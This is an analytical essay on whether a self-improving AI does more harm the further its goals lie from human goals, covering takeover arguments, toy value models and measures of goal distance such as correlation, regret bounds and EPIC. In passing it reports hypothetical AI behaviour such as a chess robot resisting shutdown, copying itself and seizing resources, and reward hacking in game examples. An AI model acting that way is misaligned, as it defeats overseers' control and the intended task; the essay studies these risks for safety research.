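# Does a larger gap between an AI's goals and human goals make a self-improving AI more harmful?

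## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from the goals people have for it. Since the 2000s, researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have argued that a misaligned system far more capable than any human could reshape the world to suit its own goals. A common version of the argument holds that a powerful AI does more harm the further its goals are from human goals.

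Call the difference between the objective an AI in fact pursues and the human objective that serves as the standard of comparison the goal gap. The word "misaligned" says little about the size of this gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several philosophers' definitions of the word and finds one idea common to them, that of goals or behaviour which people did not intend or would not want. On that definition it would be no surprise if artificial agents were misaligned to some degree, and an argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger sense of the word. The argument from degree tries to supply it:

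1. A system that has improved itself far enough can bring about the state of the world that its objective ranks highest.
2. That state differs from the one people would choose.
3. The larger the difference between the two objectives, the lower the value of the resulting state by human lights.
4. So the harm grows with the goal gap.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to imply some loss, unless people rank the two states equally, but only premise 3 is about how large that loss is.

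The first premise goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al., 2023). Later writers focused on this condition. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, argues that even a chess-playing robot, if powerful and carelessly designed, would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources in order to play chess.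 *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including maximising the number of paperclips.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) combines these strands into four theses. One, which is close to premise 1, is that self-improvement can raise an AI's capability quickly by human standards, so the preferences of the first AI to improve itself strongly may determine most of what happens afterward. Two others support premise 2: minds with almost any preferences are possible, and human values take so much information to specify that no short instruction, such as to make people happy, will convey them. The last, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals share subgoals such as survival and gaining resources.

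Premise 3 is harder to trace. Yudkowsky concludes that there is a very large difference in value between solving the problem of an AI's goals and failing to solve it, but he doesn't establish how value changes between those two outcomes. Grace (2022) identifies this omission in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She argues that showing nobody can align an AI perfectly is not enough to establish doom, because what matters is whether its goals can come close enough to human goals, and nobody knows how close that is.

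### Utility functions, proxies and optimisation power

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Some sets of preferences can't be represented this way. Omohundro's example is a traveller who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. No three numbers fit these preferences, and the traveller drives in circles, wasting time and energy. The human objective is the ranking of outcomes used as the human reference point. Measuring how much value an AI destroys requires putting numbers on that ranking too.

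Real systems have utility functions only approximately. Grace points out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical agent, including people, falls somewhere on a spectrum between a thermostat and an exact maximiser. An AI could behave like someone who tries to make a shop profitable without searching the universe for ways to do so. Premise 1 assumes a system well towards the maximising end.

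A proxy is an objective that is used in place of the human objective and resembles it in some stated way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer whose preferences over outcomes, the "true reward", are too complex to write down. The agent therefore maximises a proxy reward, such as a hand-written count of passed software tests or a neural network that predicts human choices. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), the proxy is an incomplete version of the person's utility function.

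A bad proxy is only one source of a goal gap. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophers' review of the arguments for catastrophe, describe a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but mistakenly rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles, collecting points without end. They also describe a system that was trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and that learned to pick up shields as well. It kept doing so in places without monsters, where shields were useless. Its training goal was sensible enough, but it had learned a different one. The goal gap includes both kinds of error because it is measured from the objective the AI actually pursues.

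Optimisation power is how strongly a system can shift the world towards outcomes its objective ranks highly. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that could steer the board into positions it rated as winning while Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried to steer it elsewhere. A system with more optimisation power can confine the result to a smaller share of the possible outcomes.

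Self-improvement is an AI raising its own capability or building more capable successors, possibly in repeated rounds. Yudkowsky uses the term broadly, to include an AI that earns money to buy more server time as well as one that rewrites its own code. How far the process goes depends on the return from each round, which he compares to the number of new neutrons each neutron produces in a nuclear pile. If the return is below one, the gains shrink until progress stops. If it is slightly above one, AI progress resembles economic growth, and no single system contributes more than a small part of it. A single system gets far ahead of everyone else only if the return is far above one, and premise 1, read as a claim about one self-improving system, needs a return roughly that high. Bales and colleagues mention that AI could also gain comparable power if many copies cooperated, or if people handed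 over control because the systems were useful.

### Harm compared with what?

Premise 3 refers to lower value, and calling an outcome "harm" means its value is lower than some baseline. Writers on the subject use at least three baselines, and they also discuss outcomes worse than the lowest of them.

The most demanding standard is the best achievable outcome. Regret is the value of that outcome minus the value of the actual outcome, with both measured by the human objective. An AI that cured every disease but achieved only half of the possible good would have high regret, though few people would call it harmful.

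If harm is measured against the present world, an AI does harm only if it leaves things worse than they were. Marklund and colleagues formalize this baseline as "contemporary value", the best expected result of a policy that contains no information about either the environment or the designer's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does no damage.

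An empty universe is a much lower baseline. Grace uses it in setting out the standard case for AI risk, in which the outcomes a superhuman AI aims for are probably about as bad as an empty universe by human lights. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, where rewards run from −1 to 1, the nearest equivalent is "primordial value", the result when a highly competent agent optimises a goal unrelated to the designer's. They are interested in settings where this is close to zero and far below contemporary value. Because it is more competent than the robot on the floor, a robot with superhuman intelligence and a randomly generated goal will rearrange the world into something that may look nothing like the present one.

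Some outcomes could be worse than an empty universe. An agent that maximised the exact negative of the true reward would typically end far below primordial value. Marklund and colleagues call any performance below a safety threshold catastrophic. They set that threshold between primordial and contemporary value, so such outcomes count as catastrophic, but the catastrophes they have in mind are milder and lie between those two values.

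It is easy to switch from one baseline to another. Bales and colleagues, for instance, count both globally devastating harm and threats to human potential as catastrophic. Devastating harm leaves the world worse than it is now, whereas lost potential is closer to regret.

### A case where the claim holds

Suppose every possible state of the world lies on a line from 0 to 1, and the state at point x has a value to humans of 1 − x². The best state, x = 0, has a value of 1, and the worst, x = 1, has a value of 0, which can stand for an empty universe. If an AI's objective is highest at x = d and the AI is powerful enough to move the world there, the goal gap is d and the regret is 1 − (1 − d²) = d².

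A gap of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.01, and a gap of 0.5 causes a loss of 0.25. A larger gap always causes a greater loss, as premise 3 requires, but the increase is far from proportional. The value curve is flat near its peak, so small errors cause little loss, while making the gap five times as large makes the loss twenty-five times as large.

Place the present world at x = 0.6, where its value is 0.64, and the baselines come apart.

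| Goal gap d | Value reached | Regret | Change from the present world | Margin above an empty universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.35 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.11 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

The AI with a gap of 0.5 produces an outcome a quarter short of the best one, which still leaves people better off than they are today. An AI makes the world worse only if its gap is above 0.6. No outcome on this line is worse than an empty universe, but only because the line stops at 1.

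The result does not depend on the particular formula. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, makes the general point that if human values behave like a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, a small change in their parameters moves the optimum, and its value, only slightly. But the example assumes that value falls smoothly in every direction away from the best state, and it has only one direction. It also assumes that a single number, d, measures both how far apart the two objectives are and how far the world ends up from where people want it.

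### Other shapes the relation could take

Harm could grow steadily as the gap between the AI's goals and human goals widens, or it could be nearly total even when the gap is tiny. It could also depend on the kind of goals the AI has, with the size of the gap hardly mattering. Finally, an AI with goals close to human goals could do more harm than one with goals far from them.

Near-total loss occurs if we change the example so that states within 0.01 of the best are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. An AI with a gap of 0.1 then destroys all the value, and widening its gap to 0.5 adds no further harm. Value fragility is the claim that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of human values has roughly this effect. Bales and colleagues consider this possibility when they compare an AI whose motives differ "even slightly" from ours to a genie who grants a wish too literally. *Fragility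 of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) analyses value fragility mathematically and derives conditions under which an agent with a catastrophic value function can get past an imperfect alignment technique.

The harm an AI does might depend on the kind of goal it has as well as the size of the gap. Omohundro's chess robot values winning games with no end date, so it can always use more time, energy and computers. Grace describes a chess player who cares most about winning the timed game on the board, and who would be foolish to use that time gathering resources. Neither goal is noticeably nearer to human values, but only the robot's goal gives it a reason to take over the world's computers. A goal that is easy to satisfy might be safe for a similar reason. The scale from 0 to 1 can't represent this possibility, because any two AIs with the same d would do the same harm.

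The remaining shape is the near miss, in which an AI's goals are close to human goals but wrong in a way that makes the outcome worse than indifference would. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the extreme case. Adding a minus sign in front of a correct description of human values is essentially a one-bit change, but strong optimisation then produces the worst possible outcome. If value on the line drops from 1 at the best state to −1 at x = 0.1, then climbs back to 0 by x = 0.5 and stays there, the regret is 2 for a gap of 0.1 and 1 for a gap of 0.5. The more distant AI therefore does less harm. Whether a flipped sign is a small gap depends on the measure, since it barely changes the text of the description but completely reverses the ranking of states.

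Even for a single AI, the way harm changes with the size of the gap could depend on which values differ. Grace thinks some divergence is probably harmless, but allows that any divergence could be harmful along some dimensions of value.

### The goal gap and capability are separate variables

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, with each possible agent as a point. He allows for some constraints, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex goals. The picture concerns what is logically possible, so it leaves open whether more capable systems will in practice tend to have better or worse goals. Bales and colleagues report an objection from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also reflect on its goals and revise them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history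 have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

Harm depends on both the gap between goals and the AI's capability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that when an AI optimises an approximation of what people want, more optimisation power makes harm more likely and more severe. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) separates frequency from severity in a formula for expected harm, H = εr^t. The term ε is the share of test tasks on which a model misbehaves, so it measures frequency rather than the distance between goals. The term r^t is the harm from one instance of misbehaviour, which grows over time t as models become more capable. If ε halves while r^t triples, expected harm rises by half.

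The smooth example shows the same thing for the goal gap. The present world is again at x = 0.6. A weak AI with a gap of 0.9 that can move the world only halfway to its target leaves the world at x = 0.75, with a value of about 0.44. A stronger AI with a gap of 0.8 that moves the world all the way to its target leaves a value of 0.36, so it does more harm despite its smaller gap.

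## Which human goals the gap is measured from

Human goals don't reduce to a single point, although the line from 0 to 1 put the human ideal at x = 0. What someone asks for, what they do and what they would want after thinking it over can all differ, and different people want different things. An AI's distance from "human goals" therefore depends on which of these we measure from.

### What people ask for, what they want and what is good

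A person's instructions are the easiest version of their goals to identify. Following them literally is dangerous, as King Midas found when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) uses Midas to explain why many researchers would rather have an AI follow the person's intentions. He adds that people can also intend things that are irrational, misinformed or harmful.

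Revealed preferences are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. Their advantage is that an AI can observe them, but Gabriel points out that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and that everyday behaviour is a poor guide to what people want in emergencies. People also choose things that hurt them, through ignorance or addiction, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that even a click on a link may not benefit the person or reflect their values.

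Considered preferences are what a person would want with more knowledge and better reasoning. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request but not get him the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become the people we would like to be and had developed together. An AI would act on it only where those wishes agree.

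Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The distance is short for Fred's wish for box B, because he would agree at once that he wants it. If the distance were long, he wouldn't understand the wish. Yudkowsky trusts such long-distance wishes more as warnings than as commands. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill our lives with them.

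A person who reasons better may still have cruel goals, so the list needs a separate entry for what is in fact good. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that humanity includes sadists, and that its moral record suggests an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also examine arguments that natural selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth. If the most ambitious of these were right, nobody could make even a reasonable guess at the correct values, or at an AI's distance from them. If a milder version were right, our values would be roughly correct, and an AI that shared them would make only tolerable moral errors. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. In practice, Gabriel argues, an AI can only match somebody's beliefs about value.

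Suppose a man asks a video app to stop him after one hour each evening, but he watches for three hours whenever the app lets him. If he thought it over with his sleep records in front of him, he would settle on an hour and a half. But the best thing he could do is watch nothing and sit with his sick father, who is alone in the next room. One AI steers the man towards three hours, and another holds him to one.

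| Human objective | Hours it favours | Gap of the three-hour AI | Gap of the one-hour AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Revealed preferences | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Considered preferences | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| What is good | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two AIs are the same in every row. If the standard is what the man does, the three-hour AI is perfectly aligned and the other is two hours off, and the reverse is true if the standard is what he asked for. Hours are a crude measure of distance, but a more sophisticated measure would still require choosing between these standards.

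### People who want different things

Adding a second person makes the human objective even harder to identify. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. More knowledge might not bring their wishes together. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so a majority vote would not settle such cases. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

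Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, leave the disagreement in place and score it. Their model takes a population of people and AIs and divides life into problem areas. Any two goals in an area have a conflict value c, from 0 for fully compatible to 1 for mutually exclusive, and each agent has a weight w, from 0 to 1, for how much it cares about the area. With one goal per agent in each area, the score is:

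misalignment in an area = the average, over all pairs of agents, of c × √(w₁ × w₂)

One of their examples has three agents: a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. In food shopping, every pair of goals has a conflict of only 0.1, and the score is 0.09. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to move inventory and the recommender maximises the value of the basket at checkout. The customer and the recommender have a conflict of 0.9 and weights of 0.6 and 1, which gives 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1), or about 0.70. The customer and the retailer contribute 0.32, and the retailer and the recommender 0.25, so the three pairs average 0.42. The score across both areas is 0.26, which hides how much more conflict the customer faces in household goods than in food. Part of that conflict is purely human, since the customer and the retailer would score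 0.32 on household goods with no AI involved.

The inputs are illustrative, but the formula itself can give a low score even when a powerful AI's goal conflicts with everyone else's. If 999 people share one goal and a single AI has an incompatible one, with every weight at 1, only the pairs that include the AI conflict. Those are 0.2% of all pairs, so the score is 0.002. Two equal camps of people with incompatible goals would score about 0.5. Kierans and colleagues state that their model ignores power relations, so the score stays at 0.002 even if the AI can overrule all 999 people. Premise 3 depends on the distance between one particular agent and the rest, but the score measures how common conflict is across the population. Averaging only the pairs that include the AI would give 1 in the first example.

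### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that "the values of humanity" can serve as a target. The more people we include, the fewer preferences they all share, until effectively none are left. Abstract values such as justice and welfare may survive, but they are too coarse to guide a system's actions.

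LaCroix borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means the person or group for whom an agent acts. Misalignment can arise because the objective is a poor proxy for what the principal wants, because the principal can't see what the agent is doing, or because different principals want different things. These causes combine in predictive policing. A system meant to reduce crime learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have patrolled, so it sends more police to the same places. The people who live there have the least access to the system and the least chance of correcting it. Because a system can serve one principal well and another badly, LaCroix would replace the question "Is it aligned?" with whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what harm it does. The last question requires judging which errors matter and whether the benefits justify them.

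Whose goals the gap is measured from should depend on how far the system's influence reaches. Dale and Saad see nothing wrong in principle with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, provided it can significantly affect only the owner, but they object to letting one person's whims direct a system that could shape humanity's whole future. The AI in premise 1 could shape that future, so its principals have to include everyone.

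Some claims about an AI's goals don't depend much on which people's goals they are compared with. People who disagree about the best future may still reject some of the same futures, and almost everyone ranks the present world above an empty universe. Yudkowsky relies on a similar asymmetry when he asks for less consensus to prevent a narrow set of outcomes than to steer humanity into one. Disagreement between people matters more to the question of how far an AI falls short of the best outcome than to the question of whether it would kill everyone.

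LaCroix also argues that for sufficiently complex objectives, degrees of misalignment are impossible to measure, even in principle. He reasons that if we could reliably measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective, we could use that measure to design a better proxy. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for the gap, but it doesn't seem to rule out all comparison, because people can often tell that one system has served them worse than another without being able to write down everything they want. LaCroix himself makes this kind of judgement about predictive policing.

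### The distance between two people as a yardstick

If no AI can match everybody's goals, perhaps an acceptable gap is one no larger than the gap between two people. People disagree about religion, money and how to bring up children, and still live and work together. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that if adding agents with different values always made things worse for us, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. The commenter doubts that a world of 800 million people would be better than one of 8 billion, even from a selfish point of view.

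If we measure the gap against the distance between two people's goals, the result depends on which two people we pick. They could be Fred and Steve from another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which Fred hates Steve and decides to murder him.

Even decent neighbours with different values live under laws and need each other's cooperation, and no person has ever been able to remake the world unopposed. Their peaceful coexistence is therefore evidence about these limits on their power as much as about their values. Population growth spreads power among more people, whereas premise 1 describes an AI that concentrates it.

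Strong optimisation could also expose differences in human values that rarely show in ordinary life. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) describes moral views that all favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor, but diverge when taken to extremes. A religious view has everyone singing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, while a rule-based view makes everyone a libertarian.

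The same thing can happen on the line from 0 to 1. Suppose one person's ideal is at 0, another's is at 0.1, and the present world is at 0.6. Both want the world to move towards 0.1, so they are allies until it gets there. Then the second person wants to stop and the first wants to continue to 0. If the first person can push the world to 0, the second loses 0.01 in value under the smooth value curve, but loses everything under the narrow one, where only states within 0.01 of the ideal have any value.

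Comparing the gap with the differences between people can't show that a small gap is safe without an assumption about how harm grows with the gap. But the comparison does raise a problem for anyone who thinks value is fragile. *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* reports that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this problem by asking how much human values differ. If they differ enough to destroy fragile value, giving unlimited power to another person would be about as disastrous as giving it to a misaligned AI. If they differ by less, an AI whose values fall within the same range would be tolerable too.

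### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer tests whether it would be enough for a group to agree on its goals and have an AI that matches them faithfully. Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants want, judged by the ants' own concepts, and tells the story through seven short memoirs by such humans.

In the first case, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and when an epidemic kills colony after colony, they carry on with their duties. Their goals seem as close as they could be to the ants' present concerns. The ants are presumably no worse off than they would be without human help, but the regret is enormous because the humans could have learned how to stop the disease.

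Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. Some get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they start to farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies to spear. If the ants could understand this, they would rather have no humans at all. If humans may act only in ways that ants recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop an antifungal. Other humans treat the ant hill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to defend it. Their ants are safe but can never leave Earth, though they might have wanted to, even if it meant slightly different hills.

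In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences sets aside the ants' present goals and tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it sends ants into space at close to the speed of light so that they can see other colonies develop at an accelerated rate. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has a meaningful answer, because an ant that could understand such options would no longer be much like an ant. The Council's project is an extreme case of Yudkowsky's long distance. If the Council gave up and maximised ant pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants.

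The gap could instead be measured from moral facts, if there are any, which a superintelligent AI might discover for itself. Conitzer wonders whether people would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. In that case, an AI whose goals matched what is good would still be very far from what almost anyone wants.

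How far the story applies to people depends on how much more intelligent the AI is. Conitzer thinks humans, with language, culture and some help from AI, might follow explanations that no ant could. He isn't confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what we can understand. If the AI's intelligence were closer to ours, people could at least look at the options and change their minds. Matching their present goals would then be a reasonable start, as long as the AI let them revise those goals.

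Any measure of how far an AI is from human goals therefore has to specify which people, which version of their goals and which area of life it covers, and include a rule for cases where the people disagree. For example, the shop's recommender is far from what the customer wants when buying household goods and close to what the retailer wants when selling food. The gap and the harm also have to be measured by the same standard. The three-hour AI has no gap from the man's revealed preferences and the one-hour AI has a gap of two hours, yet the three-hour AI does more harm by the standard of what is good. This apparent counterexample to premise 3 arises only because the gap is measured by one standard and the harm by another.

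## Ways to measure the distance between two goals

Once we have chosen a human objective, we still need a way to measure how far an AI's objective is from it. We could measure this distance in hours for the man with the video app, but that doesn't work for most goals. Researchers have proposed several more general measures, and which of two AIs is closer to human goals can depend on the measure used.

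### Why subtracting the scores doesn't work

Subtracting one utility function from another, outcome by outcome, does not reliably measure the distance between two goals, because a utility function has no natural unit or zero. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. Suppose people score three outcomes at 0, 5 and 10, and an AI scores them at 0, 500 and 1,000. The scores differ by as much as 990, but the AI ranks the outcomes just as people do and would accept the same gambles between them.

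Subtraction can also make opposite goals look close. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that if we shrink all the scores of a goal and its exact reverse towards zero, the difference between them becomes as small as we like, even though an AI with one goal still wants whatever an AI with the other most wants to avoid.

Which rescalings preserve an AI's preferences depends on whether it faces uncertainty. If the scores only have to rank outcomes that are certain, we can also square them, because 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 25 and 100, in the same order. But squaring changes how the AI values gambles. On the original scores, a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth 5, the same as the middle outcome. On the squared scores, it is worth 50, twice as much as the middle outcome. Since any real AI acts under uncertainty, only multiplying the scores by a positive number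 and adding a constant preserves its preferences.

One way around the problem is to agree on a common scale for both goals. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* does this in one of its models, where 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best. The more elaborate measures instead convert each utility function to a standard form before comparing them.

### Two goals and ten outcomes

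Suppose people score ten possible outcomes from 1 to 10, and two AIs with different goals score them in the same units. Goal A matches the human scores except that it gives outcome 1, the worst, a score of 11. Goal B keeps outcome 10 on top with a score of 10 but reverses the other nine, so outcome 1 scores 9 and outcome 9 scores 1.

The simplest measure is the share of outcomes on which the two sets of scores differ. A differs from people on one outcome in ten. B differs on eight, because it reverses the scores of nine outcomes and the middle one, outcome 5, keeps its score. This measure ignores the size of each disagreement. An AI that scored everything 0.001 too high would disagree with people about every outcome and still make the same choices. We could count only disagreements above some tolerance, but A's single error would still count for little. Counting the bits of information needed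 to correct a goal has a similar weakness, since one wrong score takes little information to fix.

A second measure is the largest disagreement on any single outcome. This is 10 for A, which scores outcome 1 at 11, and 8 for B, which is off by that amount on outcomes 1 and 9.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores tend to rise together. It ranges from +1 for perfect agreement, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for perfect opposition. Changing the unit or zero point of either scale does not affect it. A's correlation with the human scores is +0.45, and B's is −0.45.

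The last measure is regret, which is the number of points people lose when the AI can choose freely. An AI with goal A picks outcome 1 and people lose 9 points, while an AI with goal B picks outcome 10 and people lose none.

| Measure | Goal A | Goal B | Which looks closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes in dispute | 10% | 80% | A |
| Correlation with human scores | +0.45 | −0.45 | A |
| Largest disagreement | 10 | 8 | B |
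| Regret with a free choice | 9 | 0 | B |

The first two measures have some use, because they predict what a weak AI would do. Suppose the AI sees two of the ten outcomes at random and takes the one its goal scores higher. Picking at random would yield 5.5 on average. Under A the AI averages 6.33, since it picks the worse outcome only when outcome 1 is one of the two, which happens a fifth of the time. Under B it averages 4.67, because it picks the worse outcome unless outcome 10 is one of the two. A still does better on average when the AI sees three or four outcomes. When it sees five, B does better, with 5.83 against 5.17, and an AI that sees all ten gets 1 under A and 10 under B.

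Correlation measures how similarly two goals score all possible outcomes, but a sufficiently powerful AI makes one outcome happen, and only that outcome's score under human goals matters to the people affected.

Simulations show the same problem with AIs that learn by trial and error. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that AIs could pursue a proxy at the expense of the true reward even when the two were highly correlated. The correlation was negative in only one of the four environments tested. In the other three, it fell as the AIs trained but stayed high.

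*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that an existing way of behaving, the base policy, leads to. In traffic with typical human drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an AI that controlled some of the traffic and maximised average speed did worse by the true reward than human drivers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a remedy from this line of research, penalising the AI for moving away from the base policy, especially when the correlation is weak. This gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, so correlation can support a guarantee for an AI that stays close to the behaviour where it was measured.

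### What the largest disagreement guarantees

The largest disagreement between the two goals on any outcome limits the harm the AI can do, however powerful it is. Let f give each outcome's value to people and g its value under the AI's goal, on a common scale, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If people like outcome x best and the AI likes outcome y best, then y is worse for people than x by at most 2ε, because f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε ≥ g(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2ε.

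1. The AI overrates y by at most ε, so f(y) ≥ g(y) − ε.
2. The AI likes y at least as much as x, so g(y) ≥ g(x).
3. The AI underrates x by at most ε, so g(x) ≥ f(x) − ε.

Putting these together gives f(y) ≥ f(x) − 2ε. Fully optimising the AI's goal costs people at most 2ε.

Suppose an AI scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and each score is within 0.01 of the outcome's value to people. If the AI picks the outcome it scores highest, people lose at most 0.02 compared with the best outcome. The loss can reach that limit. For example, if two outcomes are worth 1 and 0.98 and the AI scores both at 0.99, it has no reason to prefer the better one. The same reasoning covers a weaker AI that can't reach its favourite outcome, because any change that doesn't lower the AI's own score lowers the value to people by at most 0.02.

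This result is the closest so far to a proof of premise 3, but it proves only that the upper bound on harm rises with ε. The actual harm can be anywhere below that bound. In the ten-outcome example, B's regret is zero, although its bound is 16. A's bound is 20. Neither bound rules anything out, because the largest possible loss in that example is 9 points.

It is also hard to determine ε. Changing the score of a single outcome raised A's largest disagreement from 0 to 10, so a tester who checked only the other nine outcomes would have found a perfect match. To rely on the guarantee, we would have to know the AI's score for every outcome it could bring about, including outcomes nobody has thought of.

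### Low average error on a test

Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how people would judge an AI's behaviour, and then check its predictions on a sample of examples. This measures the average error rather than the largest one. Whether a low average error limits regret depends on which outcomes the sample contains.

Suppose the average error is ε and every possible outcome has a probability of at least p of appearing in the sample. Regret is at most the sum of the errors on two outcomes, the best one and the one the AI chooses. Each contributes at least p times its error to the average, so the regret can't exceed ε/p. With an average error of 0.001 and p = 0.01, people lose at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

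Now suppose that the worst outcome appears only once in 10,000 examples. The reward model could score it slightly above 1 when its true value is 0, and this would add only about 0.0001 to the average error. An AI free to choose any outcome would choose that one, and people would lose everything. For any nonzero limit on the average error, some sample includes the worst outcome so rarely that a reward model can meet the limit and still cause a complete loss. Once we fix a sample that covers every outcome, a small enough error does guarantee low regret, but the error must be very small when there are many possible outcomes. With a million outcomes, p is at most one in a million, and an average error of one in a million is already too large for the bound to rule out a complete loss.

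Optimisation makes the problem worse because it changes which situations come up. Developers typically collect judgements of a language model's existing answers, train a reward model on those judgements, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies how the language model's answers drift further from the ones the reward model learned from as this training continues. Retraining the reward model during the process, with more weight on old examples that resemble the new answers, improved results on summarising and chat. Because of this kind of drift, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a learned reward by the true reward that the trained AI goes on to earn, rather than by accuracy on the original data.

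### EPIC

Most AIs act over many steps, which raises another difficulty. A reward function for such an AI scores each transition, a move from one state to another by some action. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the total reward. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every step it lies in the future.

Two reward functions can look quite different and still make the same behaviour optimal. For example, one robot might earn a point for reaching a door, while a second earns the same point but also gains a little reward when it moves towards the door and loses it when it moves away. If the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) and sets the extra reward for moving from s to s′ at γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor, the extra rewards cancel over the journey except for an amount that depends only on where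 the robot starts. Both robots therefore have the same best route. This adjustment is called potential shaping, and a sensible measure of the distance between reward functions should ignore it.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that does ignore it, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The calculation first puts each reward function R into a standard form:

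C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping that lowers the reward for leaving state s also lowers the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, which cancels the change. The first term in the brackets cancels shaping that depends on the state where the AI arrives, and the last term removes any constant.

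The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions and turns it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 when ρ is −1. Two goals that differ only in shaping and scale therefore have a distance of 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a measure that can give zero for two different functions is strictly a pseudometric, which is an advantage when comparing goals.

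Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret from following one goal's best policy instead of the other's:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

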